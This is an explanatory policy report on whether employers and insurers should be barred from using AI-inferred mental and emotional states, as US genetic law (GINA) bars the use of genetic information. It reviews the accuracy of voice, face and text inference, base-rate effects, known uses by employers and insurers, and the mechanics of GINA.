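# Restricting insurer and employer use of AI-inferred mental and emotional states

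## How an inferred mental state reaches an insurance or employment decision

A mental-state attribution is a score, label or alert that software produces about an identifiable person and someone treats as evidence of how that person feels, thinks or tends to behave. The software may analyze voice recordings, video of faces, writing or phone-use logs. Its output may concern depression, stress, mood or temperament, and may be wrong. Employers and insurers have a use for such outputs because they commit money to people whose future health and conduct they cannot know in advance.

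When genetic tests began to predict disease, the US Congress and most state legislatures restricted what health insurers and employers could ask about a person's genes and how they could use the answers. Some legal scholars now want similar protection against predictions that AI systems make from other data. Whether restrictions like those on genetic information would suit inferred mental states depends on how AI systems infer those states, who holds the inferences and how they use them.

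### One applicant, two decisions

In *Governing Mental-State Inference*, Horiuchi (2026) imagines an employer who receives a score classifying a job applicant as emotionally unstable. Software derives the score either from neural signals that a wearable device records or from the applicant's writing and old online posts. Horiuchi holds everything else constant, including the score's format, its range of accuracy and how long the employer keeps it. A statute about neural data may apply only to the wearable, even though the employer receives the same score in both cases.

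Suppose a job applicant sends a cover letter and records spoken answers to interview questions, and a vendor's software scores the two together as "emotionally unstable". In the same month, the applicant applies for long-term disability insurance. This insurance pays a monthly income to people who become disabled for an extensive time, typically two years or longer, according to the *Glossary of Insurance Terms* from the NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators. The vendor sells the score to the insurer. The employer rejects the applicant, the insurer offers a policy at a higher premium, and neither mentions the score.

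That chain is hypothetical, but a person can lose a job and insurance cover together. Roberts (2010), in *Preempting Discrimination*, describes how Terri Sergeant, a manager at an insurance company, lost her job after she was diagnosed with alpha-1 antitrypsin deficiency, a genetic condition that leads to progressive lung disease. She soon lost her disability, health and life insurance as well.

### Collection, attribution, use

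There are three stages between a job application and a rejection: someone collects data, software infers a mental state from it, and an institution acts on the inference. Horiuchi attaches separate legal duties to each stage, and the duties accumulate from one stage to the next.

Collection includes both the raw data and the circumstances that elicit it, such as the task, the prompt and the interface. An applicant asked about a bad week at work will sound different from one asked to explain a spreadsheet. Often no one asks the person for the data. *What Genetic Testing Teaches About Predictive Health Analytics Regulation* (Hoffman, 2019) describes how LexisNexis, a data company, combined insurance claims, health records, housing information and records of people's family and social ties into health risk scores without asking patients. US law did not require it to ask. A legislature can intervene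 at this stage by forbidding employers to request or buy the data, or by requiring notice and consent.

In Horiuchi's scheme, a heart-rate reading is only a physiological measurement until the attribution stage, when somebody converts it into a statement about anxiety or mood. That statement is an attribution even if the vendor sells it under a name like "engagement" or "risk". It can then be stored, shared and used far from the setting that produced it. IBM researchers, for example, built a speech classifier to predict psychosis in patients already at high risk. Good performance in that group would not establish that the classifier works on people applying for office jobs. Rules at this stage can require the vendor to test the score for its intended purpose, give the applicant access to the score and a right to correct it, restrict resale, or stop the vendor from generating the score at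 all.

An insurer or employer uses an inferred mental state when it rejects an applicant or charges a higher premium because of it. A law can forbid such decisions or allow them on conditions, such as review by a person with real authority to depart from the score. Horiuchi argues that compliance at this stage does not repair what went wrong earlier. An applicant's signature on an insurer's consent form does not justify secret scoring during the job interview, and a lawfully made recording does not make an unreliable score valid.

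Different actors also handle different stages. In the applicant's case, the employer gathers the material, the vendor produces the score, and the employer and the insurer each act on it. Under a rule that binds only employers, the vendor could still sell the score to the insurer.

### What each institution wants from the score

The Insurance Post's *Glossary* defines underwriting as the process by which an insurer examines a risk, decides whether to accept it, classifies it and sets the rate. For example, an insurer underwrites an applicant when it reads their medical questionnaire and offers cover at a quarter above the standard price. Risk classification, the classifying step, means sorting people into groups by characteristics related to expected claims, as when a life insurer puts smokers of the same age in one class and charges them all the same premium.

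Insurers have a serious reason to classify people by risk. If a price does not reflect a difference in risk, people at high risk have more reason to buy and people at low risk have less, which actuaries call adverse selection. *Risk Classification*, a draft professional standard for US actuaries that the Actuarial Standards Board opened for comment in 2023, cites the assessment societies, which failed after selling life insurance at rates that did not vary with age.

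Under the draft, an actuary needs a rational explanation that the relationship between a characteristic and claims is not "obscure, irrelevant, or arbitrary", but need not show that one causes the other. That leaves room for the applicant's score, provided that people with such scores do claim more often. The score fits less well with another part of the draft, under which actuaries should consider whether a characteristic rests on verifiable facts, or at least is hard to manipulate. The draft contrasts the loose term "blindness" with vision corrected to no better than 20/100. "Emotionally unstable" looks much more like the loose term than the measured one. A vendor might reply that a number from 0 to 100 is definite, but that does not establish that the number measures instability.

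An employer wants workers who will be productive and seldom absent, and in the United States it may also want workers who will not raise the cost of the company health plan, as Hoffman (2018) points out in *Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Data*. An insurer prices a pool of risks, so it can misjudge many individuals and still break even if its estimate of the class average is accurate. An employer filling one post has no pool over which its errors cancel out, and neither does the applicant it rejects.

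### Bans on knowing and bans on acting

An acquisition ban forbids asking for, requiring, buying or generating a kind of information. An employer breaks it by running an interview recording through emotion-scoring software, even if no manager opens the result. A use ban forbids basing a decision on the information, however the employer or insurer got it. If a vendor sends the score unasked along with the interview transcript, the employer still may not reject the applicant because of the score.

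Most anti-discrimination law restricts how information is used. The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008 (GINA) also restricts inquiries, which *GINA, Big Data, and the Future of Employee Privacy* (Areheart and Roberts, 2019) treats as a departure from the traditional pattern. Restricting inquiries makes sense because a rejected applicant can seldom prove what moved a hiring manager, whereas buying or licensing software leaves records, and a manager who never had the score cannot have relied on it. However, an employer without individual information may fall back on cruder guesses about groups. GINA binds employers and health insurers but not disability insurers, so a law with the same coverage would leave applicants for disability insurance unprotected.

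Use bans also differ in what they count as discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone worse because of a protected trait, such as rejecting an applicant for having depression. Disparate impact means harm to a protected group from a rule that does not mention the trait. Areheart and Roberts give the example of a height requirement. Genes associated with height may also carry a raised risk of heart disease, so an employer who hires by height could screen people by their genes without seeing a genetic test. A minimum score for "vocal energy" could have a similar effect if people with depression fail it more often than others. GINA covers only disparate treatment. If a mental-state law had the same limit, an employer could drop the word "unstable", keep the vocal measurement and hire much as before, as long as nobody could show that it intended to screen out a protected group.

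### Harm from a wrong score and harm from a right one

The score can hurt the applicant in two ways, which Horiuchi calls the error pathway and the success pathway.

In the error pathway, an institution relies on an inference that is wrong. For example, software might mistake an applicant's flat voice for a sign of mental disturbance when the applicant has a cold or is speaking a second language. The wrong score does harm only if someone uses it. Hoffman lists several ways health predictions go wrong. The underlying records may contain errors, or come from a health system whose patients differ from the people to whom the model is later applied. A model may also fit its training data so closely that it does poorly on new cases, or it may go out of date. Billing also distorts the records, since hospitals often design electronic records to maximise what they can charge.

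In the success pathway, the inference is accurate. Suppose an applicant has a history of depression, has chosen to tell no one, and can do the job well. The score reveals that history to insurers and employers, the two institutions with most reason to act on it. A correction procedure does not help, because the score is correct. Improving the software makes the problem worse, because a more accurate score is more useful to anyone who wants to exploit it.

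These pathways call for different law. A duty to validate the software addresses errors but doesn't help applicants whom the software has described correctly. A ban on use protects applicants whether or not the software is right about them, and nobody has to determine which is the case. But a ban also stops insurers from using scores that do predict claims, so their objection to it is strongest when the technology works.

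An inference can be partly right, as genetics shows most clearly. Hoffman cites figures that give a woman with a harmful BRCA1 mutation a 55 to 65 per cent chance of developing breast cancer by the age of seventy. An insurer who charges all such women more may be right about the mutation and the group's risk, but still wrong about more than a third of the individuals. An applicant's mental-state label raises the same two questions of whether it describes the applicant and whether people it does describe miss more work or make more claims. A vendor can have good evidence on one question and none on the other.

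### Why genetics became the comparison

People were uneasy about what employers and insurers might learn from their genes because an interviewer cannot see genes, nobody chooses them, and a test can identify a healthy person as likely to become ill decades before any illness appears, if it ever does. Depression, or a tendency towards it, has many of the same features.

The comparison with GINA also appeals because Congress passed that law when, as both supporters and opponents agreed, there was little evidence of past genetic discrimination. Roberts describes it as the first preemptive anti-discrimination statute in American history. Earlier employment laws on race, age and disability responded to exclusion that was already widespread. There were some cases of misuse before GINA. Employees who sued Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory said it had tested job candidates' blood and urine for sickle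 cell, syphilis and pregnancy without their knowledge. The railway company Burlington Northern had secretly tested workers who complained of carpal tunnel syndrome for a genetic predisposition to it. In one survey, doctors and genetic service providers knew of 582 people who had been refused work or insurance over a genetic predisposition, a number its authors called modest compared with the total number of patients seen.

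Congress still acted, thirteen years after the first bill, partly because fear of genetic discrimination was itself doing harm. People who expect an employer or insurer to use a genetic test against them may decline to take it. Areheart and Roberts read the Act as designed to give just enough protection to encourage testing. Roberts acknowledges that if genetic discrimination never becomes common after such early legislation, nobody will be able to tell whether the law prevented it or was never needed.

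Hoffman contrasts this early caution, which produced task forces and hundreds of academic articles, with the limited response to health predictions from other data. In a 2018 essay, Hoffman argues that the law is inconsistent because it stops an employer from rejecting a healthy person over a genetic risk but allows the same rejection when the risk comes from an AI forecast. The argument is persuasive for forecasts of disease. The label "emotionally unstable" may be such a forecast, but it may equally describe a mood on the day of the interview or a lifelong temperament, and neither is a future illness.

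The analogy with genetic testing could therefore fail for three reasons, the most obvious being that mental states change. Inherited DNA stays largely the same for life, while depression lifts and returns. Horiuchi cites a study in which Balliu and colleagues predicted such changes within individuals from passively recorded smartphone data. A score can be accurate in March and wrong by September, and a disability policy may run for decades, which weakens the case for relying on an old score. Because mental states change, employers and insurers also have a motive to keep measuring them, which they never had with genetic tests.

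Employers also don't need a test to infer a mental state. Even the secret screening at Lawrence Berkeley required blood and urine, but the employer in the applicant's case already has the letter and the recording, as does every employer who asks for them. A ban on requesting mental-state information would not apply, because the employer never requests it. To be useful, a ban would have to cover generating the score from material the employer lawfully holds.

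Finally, the person may never find out about the inference. Patients who consider a genetic test usually receive counselling beforehand and a result afterwards. People scored by a data broker may receive neither, and Hoffman imagines someone learning of a risk of cognitive decline from an advertisement for memory-enhancing products. Not knowing can also make it harder to sue. The Lawrence Berkeley employees knew that their blood had been taken but not what the laboratory was testing for. When they sued, a district court threw out all their claims as too late, ruling that the time limit had started to run when they took the tests. An appeal court revived part of the case, and the laboratory settled for $2.2 million.

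## How AI systems infer mental states, how accurately, and who uses the results

To build a system that scores job applicants as "emotionally unstable", a vendor collects recordings or texts from many people, pairs each one with a label for that person's mental state, and trains a model to predict the label. The label might be a questionnaire score, a clinician's diagnosis or the opinion of someone paid to look at photographs. The model then assigns the same kind of label to new recordings or texts. Published accuracy figures measure how well a model reproduces the labels, so they mean little if the labels were poor.

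Researchers usually measure depression with the PHQ-9, a questionnaire on which people report how often they have had each of nine symptoms. Scores run from 0 to 27, and 10 is the usual threshold for moderate depression. The PHQ-8 leaves out the question about suicidal thoughts. Researchers measure personality using people's ratings of themselves on the "Big Five" traits of openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Neuroticism, a tendency towards anxiety and low mood, comes closest to "emotionally unstable".

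Sensitivity is the share of depressed people whom the software flags, and specificity is the share of people without depression whom it does not flag. Both depend on where the vendor sets the threshold. The area under the curve (AUC), which does not depend on the threshold, is the chance that a randomly chosen depressed person scores higher than a randomly chosen person without depression, so 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect. For personality traits, researchers usually report the correlation between the model's scores and people's own, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

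### Faces

A facial emotion system feeds a webcam image into a convolutional neural network, a model that detects local visual patterns and combines them into larger ones. The network scores each emotion on a fixed list, and the system outputs the emotion with the highest score. Autischer, Waxnegger and Kowald (2026), in *Self-Certification of High-Risk AI Systems*, rebuilt such a system, which an art installation had used to change a film's plot according to the viewer's expression. The data for the first version included too little information about the race and age of the people pictured to check whether the system worked equally well across these groups. With better data, the team made the system more accurate and its performance more even across groups.

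That work improves the match between the output and the labels, but the labels are still other people's readings of a face. *Who Determines the Meaning of an Emotion?* (Inoshita, 2026) points out that annotators often disagree about the same example, and argues that some of this disagreement would remain however many annotators a developer hired. The software can nevertheless report high confidence in a single emotion. "Angry, 95 per cent" means that the applicant's face strongly resembles faces that annotators called angry, but the applicant may only be concentrating.

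In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the research on facial movements and emotions and found no one-to-one match between them. As Horiuchi summarises the review, they sometimes go together, but not reliably or specifically enough to diagnose an emotion regardless of context. A scowl would be a reliable sign of anger if angry people usually scowled, and a specific sign if people who weren't angry seldom did. EU lawmakers later cited similar doubts when they restricted emotion recognition at work.

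Some developers predict depression directly from the face, without first inferring emotions. HCPLive's *A voice detecting depression* reports that MoodCapture, a smartphone app from 2024, correctly identified 75 per cent of trial participants who had early symptoms. An employer would also need to know how many healthy people the app flags, which that percentage does not measure.

### Voices

Some systems infer mental states from both the words and the sound of speech. *Digital Phenotyping for Detecting Depression Severity in a Large Payor-Provider System* (Karlin, Henry and colleagues, 2025) tested one on 2,007 recorded calls between members of US health plans and case managers, who help members to manage an illness. During each call the case manager had read out the PHQ-9, a depression questionnaire, and the researchers used the answers as their label. Annotators marked that part for removal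 so that the software had to work from the rest of the conversation. One model used the raw sound of the member's voice, another used a transcript, and a weighted sum of their outputs gave a predicted PHQ-8 score.

On 671 calls that the developers had not used to tune the system, the AUC was 0.81 at the threshold of 10. When sensitivity and specificity were set equal, both were 72 per cent. The predicted score differed from the questionnaire score by about 4 points on average, on a scale where each band of severity covers about 5. This is among the better tests of the technology because it used real calls, whereas most earlier studies had used a few dozen volunteers performing set tasks.

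The study still favors the software in some respects. More than four in five of the calls were with mental health case managers, so many members were probably discussing their mood anyway. The software agreed less closely with the questionnaire on the 110 test calls about other health problems, scoring 0.46 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.55 on the mental health calls. The software also sometimes failed to separate the two speakers, which made it harder to remove the questionnaire, so some answers may have stayed in. The researchers had no data on members' race or ethnicity.

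In 42 calls, the software's score and the questionnaire's score differed by at least two severity bands. Clinicians who listened without knowing either score agreed with the software twice as often as with the questionnaire. The software could be detecting depression that people do not admit to, although the clinicians were judging from the same recordings as the software. If it is, it may still flag an applicant who answers "no" to a question about depression.

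Mazur, Costantino and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of an AI-Based Voice Biomarker Tool*, tested software from the company Kintsugi that uses only sound. They recruited 14,898 adults through social media and asked them to fill in the PHQ-9 and talk about their day for at least 25 seconds. The software scored each recording from 0 to 1. High scores counted as signs of depression, low scores as no signs, and scores in between led to a recommendation for further evaluation. In the 4,456 recordings kept for testing, sensitivity was 71.3 per cent and specificity 73.5 per cent, but both figures exclude the 20 per cent of recordings on which the software gave no answer.

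The results also differed by sex. Sensitivity was 74 per cent for women and 59 per cent for men, and specificity was 69 per cent for women and 84 per cent for men. Among people without depression, the software therefore wrongly flagged about 31 per cent of women and 16 per cent of men. An employer who rejected the applicants it flagged would turn away healthy women at nearly twice the rate of healthy men, even without using sex as a variable.

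Employees of the vendor co-wrote both studies. Models can perform much worse in other tests. *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (2026) applied a voice model trained on other people to pregnant women. The model's AUC was 0.645 against a questionnaire that concentrates on psychological symptoms, but 0.510, close to chance, against the PHQ-8, for the same women and recordings. The researchers suggest this is because the PHQ-8 also counts bodily symptoms, which pregnancy can cause. A vendor could therefore test a model on the right population and still get a misleading result by using the wrong questionnaire.

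Attempts to infer stress have been less successful. The health insurer Cigna put a voice test for stress on its website and called it "clinical grade". An independent evaluation, *Reliability and validity of a widely-available AI tool* (Yawer, Liss and Berisha, 2023), found that the test's results were not repeatable and agreed poorly with established measures of stress.

### Writing and conversation

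A large language model can score personality without special training. The user pastes in a text and asks for a score on each trait. Peters and Matz (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Infer Psychological Dispositions of Social Media Users*, tested this on people's Facebook posts using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two OpenAI models that are now several generations old. The correlation with people's own ratings averaged .29 and ranged from .22 to .33 across traits. At the average correlation, one measure accounts for about 8 per cent of the variation in the other (.29 squared).

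Better models did not by themselves change that. In *Inferring Personality From Social Media Activity Using Large Language Models* (2025), researchers had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro infer personality from two years of people's Facebook activity. Even after they averaged the models' estimates and corrected for error in the questionnaire, correlations with questionnaire scores ranged from .31 for openness down to .18 for neuroticism, the trait an employer worried about instability would most want to know.

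The kind of text seems to matter more. In *Assessing personality using zero-shot generative AI scoring of brief open-ended text*, Wright, Ringwald and colleagues (2026) had seven commercial models score people's personalities from spontaneous streams of thought and daily video diaries. The scores agreed with people's self-ratings at least as well as ratings by people who know them usually do, and the average across models agreed best. The scores also predicted daily behaviour and mental health outcomes. The University of Michigan's *Say what's on your mind, and AI can tell what kind of person you are* adds that the study did not examine whether results differ by age, gender or race.

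Interviews are closer to what employers have, and the results there are more mixed. *Personality Inference From Semistructured Interviews Using Large Language Models* (Zhu, Maharjan and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts from 518 people who had talked about their previous day and about stressful or happy experiences. When the researchers simply asked GPT-5 mini for personality scores, the best correlation with the speakers' questionnaire scores was .16, and several were around zero. They then trained another small model, GPT-4.1 mini, further (fine-tuning) on about four-fifths of the transcripts and the matching questionnaire scores. On the remaining fifth, the better of two training runs reached correlations of .72 for conscientiousness, .63 for agreeableness and about .41 for neuroticism, but the correlation for openness was slightly below zero.

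A correlation of .72 accounts for about half the variation, far more than any of the Facebook results. But it comes from one test group of roughly 100 people and a questionnaire with only ten items. The participants came from five earlier studies, of groups such as firefighters, students and patients with multiple sclerosis. If those groups differed in their average scores, a model could have done well partly by recognising that someone was a firefighter, which would not help it rank one firefighter against another. However, both models were small and more than a year old when the paper appeared, so stronger ones may do better.

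The gain from fine-tuning matters for regulation because employers can supply the training data. A large company holds thousands of interview transcripts and can ask its staff to fill in a questionnaire. *Unpacking the Validity of Open-Ended Personality Assessments Using Fine-Tuned Large Language Models*, a study aimed at organisations, also found that agreement with self-ratings rose as researchers customised the model, and that uncustomised models did worst.

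A chatbot can also steer the conversation by choosing what to ask. *Automating Personality-Based Employment Interviews* describes a chatbot that researchers built to ask candidates about their past behaviour and score their personality from the replies. The researchers found some evidence that adding these scores to a personality questionnaire improves predictions of work outcomes, but short replies without detail limited the scores' accuracy. 360info reports that a language model often gave confident personality estimates from too little text, so an employer might not notice when an estimate is unreliable.

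None of these studies of Facebook posts, diaries or research interviews involved job applicants. Applicants choose their words to make an impression, and many now write their cover letters with AI, so correlations found in candid language may not hold for them.

### Phones and wearables

A phone can record behaviour without its owner saying or writing anything. An app turns the sensor data into features such as time spent moving or hours of screen use, and the owner occasionally fills in a depression questionnaire, which provides the label a model learns to predict. Balliu and colleagues used this method to predict changes in individual people's depression. It requires a history of each person, which an employer who meets an applicant for an hour does not have. An insurer whose wellness app has run on a customer's phone for a year might have that history.

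People's answers to questions about their stress may not measure it well, so a model could predict those answers perfectly and still be predicting something other than stress. *Measuring Perceived Stress in Healthy Adults in Daily Life* (2026) reviewed the questions that smartphone studies ask people about their current stress, and found relatively few with robust evidence of validity or reliability. Many studies had adapted questionnaires that were not designed to measure stress at a given moment.

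Wearables can also infer mental states from bodily signals. SmartCap, a headband sold to mining companies, records the brain's electrical activity and converts it into a measure of alertness and fatigue. Its maker markets it as a safety device. But the employer owns the data and can set up its own reports, according to *Workplace surveillance tools* (2026), an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection of a bill to restrict such devices.

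### What a flag means among 1,000 applicants

In the best voice studies, sensitivity and specificity are a little above 70 per cent. Suppose an employer screens 1,000 job applicants, of whom 80 (8 per cent) are depressed, using software with a sensitivity of 70 per cent and a specificity of 75 per cent. The software correctly flags 56 of the 80 and misses 24. It also wrongly flags a quarter of the 920 applicants who are not depressed, which is 230 people. About one in five of the 286 flagged applicants is depressed.

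In general, the share of flagged people who are depressed is

(prevalence × sensitivity) ÷ [(prevalence × sensitivity) + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − specificity)].

With the numbers above, this is 0.056 ÷ (0.056 + 0.230), or 19.6 per cent. The share rises as the software improves:

| Sensitivity | Specificity | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Missed | Share of flagged who are depressed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
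| 70% | 75% | 56 | 230 | 24 | 20% |
| 80% | 80% | 64 | 184 | 16 | 26% |
| 90% | 90% | 72 | 92 | 8 | 44% |
| 95% | 95% | 76 | 46 | 4 | 62% |
| 99% | 99% | 79 | 9 | 1 | 90% |

The share of flagged people who have depression depends more on specificity than on sensitivity, because people without depression far outnumber those with it. Raising sensitivity alone from 70 to 95 per cent would lift that share only from 20 to 25 per cent, whereas raising specificity alone from 75 to 95 per cent would lift it to 55 per cent.

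Vendors can report that a much higher share of their flags are correct if they test on a group in which depression is common. In the study by Mazur and colleagues, 69 per cent of the people flagged scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9, but so did about 45 per cent of all participants. Mazur and colleagues note that only 8.6 per cent of Americans have major depressive episodes. At that prevalence, with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 20 per cent of the flags would be correct.

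Even an AI system that perfectly reproduced the questionnaire's results would wrongly flag many applicants. Mazur and colleagues give the PHQ-9 itself a sensitivity and specificity of 88 per cent, so among the 1,000 applicants it would correctly flag about 70 people and wrongly flag about 110. This is tolerable in a clinic, where a false alarm leads only to a conversation with a clinician, but a rejected applicant gets no second test.

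The same figures could be useful to an insurer. Among flagged applicants, 19.6 per cent are depressed, nearly six times the rate among unflagged applicants (3.4 per cent). If depression leads to more disability claims, an insurer could profit from charging the flagged group more, even though four out of five people in it are not depressed. Poor accuracy is therefore a better argument against using such scores in hiring than against using them to price insurance.

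### What employers do with the scores

Employers monitor how their workers communicate, but surveys seldom separate this from inferring emotions. *Algorithmic management in the workplace* (2025), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), reports a survey of over 6,000 mid-level managers in six countries about their firms' use of software that does part of a manager's job. TUAC, which represents trade unions at the OECD, states in *New OECD report on algorithmic management reveals urgent need for worker protections* (2025) that 55 per cent of the US firms monitored workers' conversations. An OECD policy brief on the survey gives the category as "content or tone of conversations, calls or emails", which would include a firm that only searches emails for competitors' names. Fatigue and alertness were a separate item.

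The clearest cases of actual use are in call centres. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes software that records and grades calls and coaches workers while they talk, telling them to sound happier or more empathetic. The California Federation of Labor Unions, which sponsored the bill, told the committee that MetLife and Humana had used emotion recognition software on their call-centre staff. It said supervisors received reports showing which workers had needed the most prompts. The federation has a stake in the bill, but it named both the vendor, Verint, and the users. MetLife and Humana are insurers, but in this case they were acting as employers.

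In these cases, the software rates a worker's tone, which doesn't necessarily show how the worker feels. People can sound cheerful when they are miserable, and their jobs often require it. But once a supervisor treats a flat tone as a sign of poor motivation, the rating is being used as a claim about the worker's mental state.

Employers can also monitor the tone of written messages. Teramind sells employee-monitoring software that lets clients set alerts for "toxic" language or tone and decide what to do when a worker triggers one. The company says it has more than 10,000 corporate clients, but it keeps the list private, and some of those clients may not use the tone alerts.

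Other products are marketed, but there is little evidence of what employers do with them. Affectiva sells software that analyses faces together with voice, heart rate and other signals. Emotiv offers employers brain-sensing devices and promises that knowing a worker's "true mental and cognitive state" will improve returns. The committee's analysis describes such tools as increasingly common at work but leaves open whether they are accurate. There is even less evidence on hiring. The interviewing chatbot was a research project, and Scientific American's description of employers habitually searching applicants' social media for mental health risks is a hypothetical future scenario.

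### What insurers do with the scores

Two health insurers are known to have worked with voice-based inference. Cigna offered its stress test to the public as part of a stress-management toolkit. Highmark Health supplied the calls for the study by Karlin and colleagues, which some of its employees co-wrote, and had the vendor Ellipsis Health score them. Neither insurer's project involved deciding whom to cover or what to charge. The Highmark study analyzed old recordings without members' names, and its stated aim was to find and treat depression earlier.

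The study does show how readily an insurer can produce such scores from material it already has. Members had agreed to have their calls recorded "for quality and training purposes", and an ethics board classed the project as quality improvement. According to the paper, members who have both a chronic physical illness and a mental health condition cost about three times as much as those with the physical illness alone. The paper gives this as a reason to treat depression early, but an insurer free to set prices by health could respond by charging these members more.

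Claims departments use related tools. Deloitte cites Voice IQ, a system at the insurer Zurich, as an example of software that supports claims staff during difficult calls. This is evidence that an insurer uses such software, but not that the system scores a claimant's mental state or affects a payment.

Beyond these cases, the evidence comes mostly from vendors. IAPP's *Use of 'voice biomarker' software to detect mental health problems grows* (2022), a privacy association's summary of a news report, says insurers were among the growing number of users but names none. The report it summarises, Axios' *"Voice biomarker" tech analyzes your voice for signs of depression* (2022), quotes a medical journal's view that the technology still had "a long way to go" before clinicians could endorse it. Clearspeed, whose software scores stress in the voice as a sign of risk, promotes it for insurance claims,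 and an interview in FF News also promotes it for underwriting. A company that identifies people by their walk has advertised that the health risks it detects could help set health and life insurance premiums.

There is little public evidence that insurers use inferred mental states in underwriting. None of these sources names an insurer that has refused a policy or raised a premium because of such a score. Applicants seldom learn that they were scored, so the lack of known cases is only weak evidence that the practice is rare. Still, a legislature that banned it now would be acting largely before insurers had adopted it, much as Congress did with genetic tests.

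Regulators cannot assume that the technology will stay with a few vendors. *Voice Biomarker AI in Mental Health*, by Kintsugi's founder, Grace Chang, described software that would run in the background of a telehealth or care-management call, "invisible to the patient", and alert the clinician. The company compared its results with clinicians' interviews, a better standard than a questionnaire, and reported that 35 per cent were indeterminate. *It's not easy to get depression-detecting AI through the FDA* (Hart, 2026) reported that Kintsugi failed to get clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration, which regulates medical devices. The company shut down, and Chang announced in *Kintsugi's Next Chapter* that it was releasing its models for anyone to use. An employer or insurer with recorded calls can now run the models on them without buying scores from a vendor.

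## How US genetic law restricts employers

Title II of GINA, which covers employment, bars employers from requesting, requiring or buying genetic information about a worker and from basing employment decisions on it. Employers must keep any genetic information they hold confidential. Under the U.S. Code (2022), these rules protect job applicants as well as staff. They also bind employment agencies, unions and training programmes. Private employers with fewer than 15 employees are generally exempt.

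### What counts as genetic information

Congress defined genetic information as information about a person's own genetic tests, the genetic tests of family members, and diseases or disorders that have appeared in family members. Family members include relatives as distant as great-great-grandparents and the children of first cousins. The definition excludes a person's age and sex, but it covers any request for genetic services, so an employer who learns only that an applicant has seen a genetic counsellor holds protected information.

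The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) defines a genetic test as an analysis of DNA, RNA, chromosomes, proteins or metabolites that detects genotypes, mutations or chromosomal changes. Judges can therefore check what a test analyzes and detects. Areheart and Roberts read every available federal decision on GINA up to June 2018 and found that courts had ruled that HIV tests, drug tests and routine health screenings fall outside the definition.

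The wording also makes protection depend on how someone obtained the information. Suppose software guessed from a photograph of an applicant's face that the applicant carried a certain mutation. The guess would concern the applicant's genes, but nobody would have analysed DNA or any other substance on the list, so under the statute's wording it would not be information about a genetic test.

The Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act (GINA) covers some mental health information through family history. A mother's depression is a disorder in a family member, so an employer may not ask an applicant whether depression runs in the family. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title II of the Act, addressed a similar question in *Regulations Under the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008* (2010). The federal immigration agency had asked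 whether employers could collect family medical history, such as psychiatric disability among relatives, when deciding on security clearances. The EEOC refused to allow it because Congress had listed no such exception. However, GINA does not stop an employer from scoring an applicant's own voice for depression.

### Asking is enough

An employer breaks the acquisition ban by asking for genetic information, even if the applicant doesn't answer or the employer doesn't use the answer. Areheart and Roberts describe a case in which the warehouse operator Atlas Logistics made employees give cheek swabs to find out who was defecating on the premises. Atlas took no action against them based on the results, but a federal court in Georgia still held that the testing violated GINA.

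An employer can also break the ban without meaning to acquire genetic information. The EEOC's first draft described the Act as prohibiting "deliberate acquisition". Civil liberties and genetics groups objected that the phrase implied an employer had to intend to acquire the information. They argued that an employer could also break the law by taking an obvious risk of acquiring it, for instance by asking for medical documents without telling the person to leave genetic information out. The EEOC dropped the phrase and defined "request" broadly to include searching the internet for a person in a way likely to turn up genetic information, listening in on conversations to obtain it, and asking about someone's current health in a way likely to reveal it.

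Doctors routinely ask about family history, so an employer who sends a new recruit for a medical examination can expect the doctor to collect genetic information. Several employers' groups and the American Medical Association suggested letting doctors ask any questions, as long as they did not pass genetic information on to the employer. The EEOC rejected this suggestion. The employer must tell the doctor not to collect genetic information, and if the doctor continues to do so, the employer may have to use a different doctor.

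### Using and disclosing what an employer knows

The ban on using genetic information covers hiring, firing, pay and other terms of employment, and forbids classifying workers in ways that limit their opportunities. The EEOC gives the example of an employer who learns that heart disease runs in a worker's family and moves the worker out of a job it considers too stressful. Even if the employer meant well, it acted on genetic information. The ban applies even when the employer obtained the information lawfully. Workers must show that the information was the reason for the decision, because Congress excluded disparate impact claims.

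An employer that holds genetic information must keep it in a confidential medical file, separate from personnel records. It may disclose the information only in listed circumstances, such as when the worker asks in writing, a court orders it or officials are investigating a violation. The Code of Federal Regulations (2024) does not treat genetic information from public sources as confidential. An employer who reads in a newspaper that a worker carries a breast cancer gene may tell others, but may not dismiss the worker because of the gene.

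### Lawful ways to learn it

Congress made six exceptions to the acquisition ban. Three would rarely matter for inferred moods. They cover the forms workers fill in when they take leave to care for a sick relative, the monitoring of workers exposed to toxic substances, and forensic laboratories that need their own staff's DNA to detect contaminated samples. The other three cover inadvertent acquisition, public documents and wellness programmes, through which employers could easily acquire information about a worker's state of mind.

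The exception for inadvertent acquisition covers what Congress called the "water cooler problem". A manager who asks "How are you?" and hears that a worker's father has Alzheimer's disease has not broken the law, but may not then ask whether other relatives have it or whether the worker has taken a test. A similar limit on follow-up questions would matter for chatbots that interview applicants, because each question depends on the last answer. If an applicant mentions a bad year, a chatbot designed to keep probing could soon move from a general question to a forbidden one.

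An employer who requests medical records from a doctor can protect itself by telling the doctor in the same request not to include genetic information. The EEOC then treats any genetic information that arrives anyway as inadvertently acquired. The same approach would work well for software. An employer who buys interview transcripts could instruct the vendor not to score the speakers' emotions, and would have a defence if the file included scores anyway. Without that instruction, an employer who chose a product known to include emotion scores could not plausibly claim to have received them inadvertently.

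The exception for public documents lets employers buy newspapers, magazines and books that happen to contain family medical history, such as an obituary of a worker's parent. It does not cover medical databases or court records. The EEOC extended the exception to television and the internet, but not to pages that require an individual's permission or membership of a particular group to view. A blog open to anyone who creates a password therefore counts as public, but a social media profile visible only to approved friends does not.

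The exception protects a manager who searches for a worker's name and happens to find a genetic condition. It does not protect an employer who looks for genetic information, for example by searching for the name together with a genetic marker, or who uses a source likely to contain such information, such as a commercial database of identifiable health records. A mental-state law with the same limits would stop employers from buying a data broker's list of people likely to be depressed.

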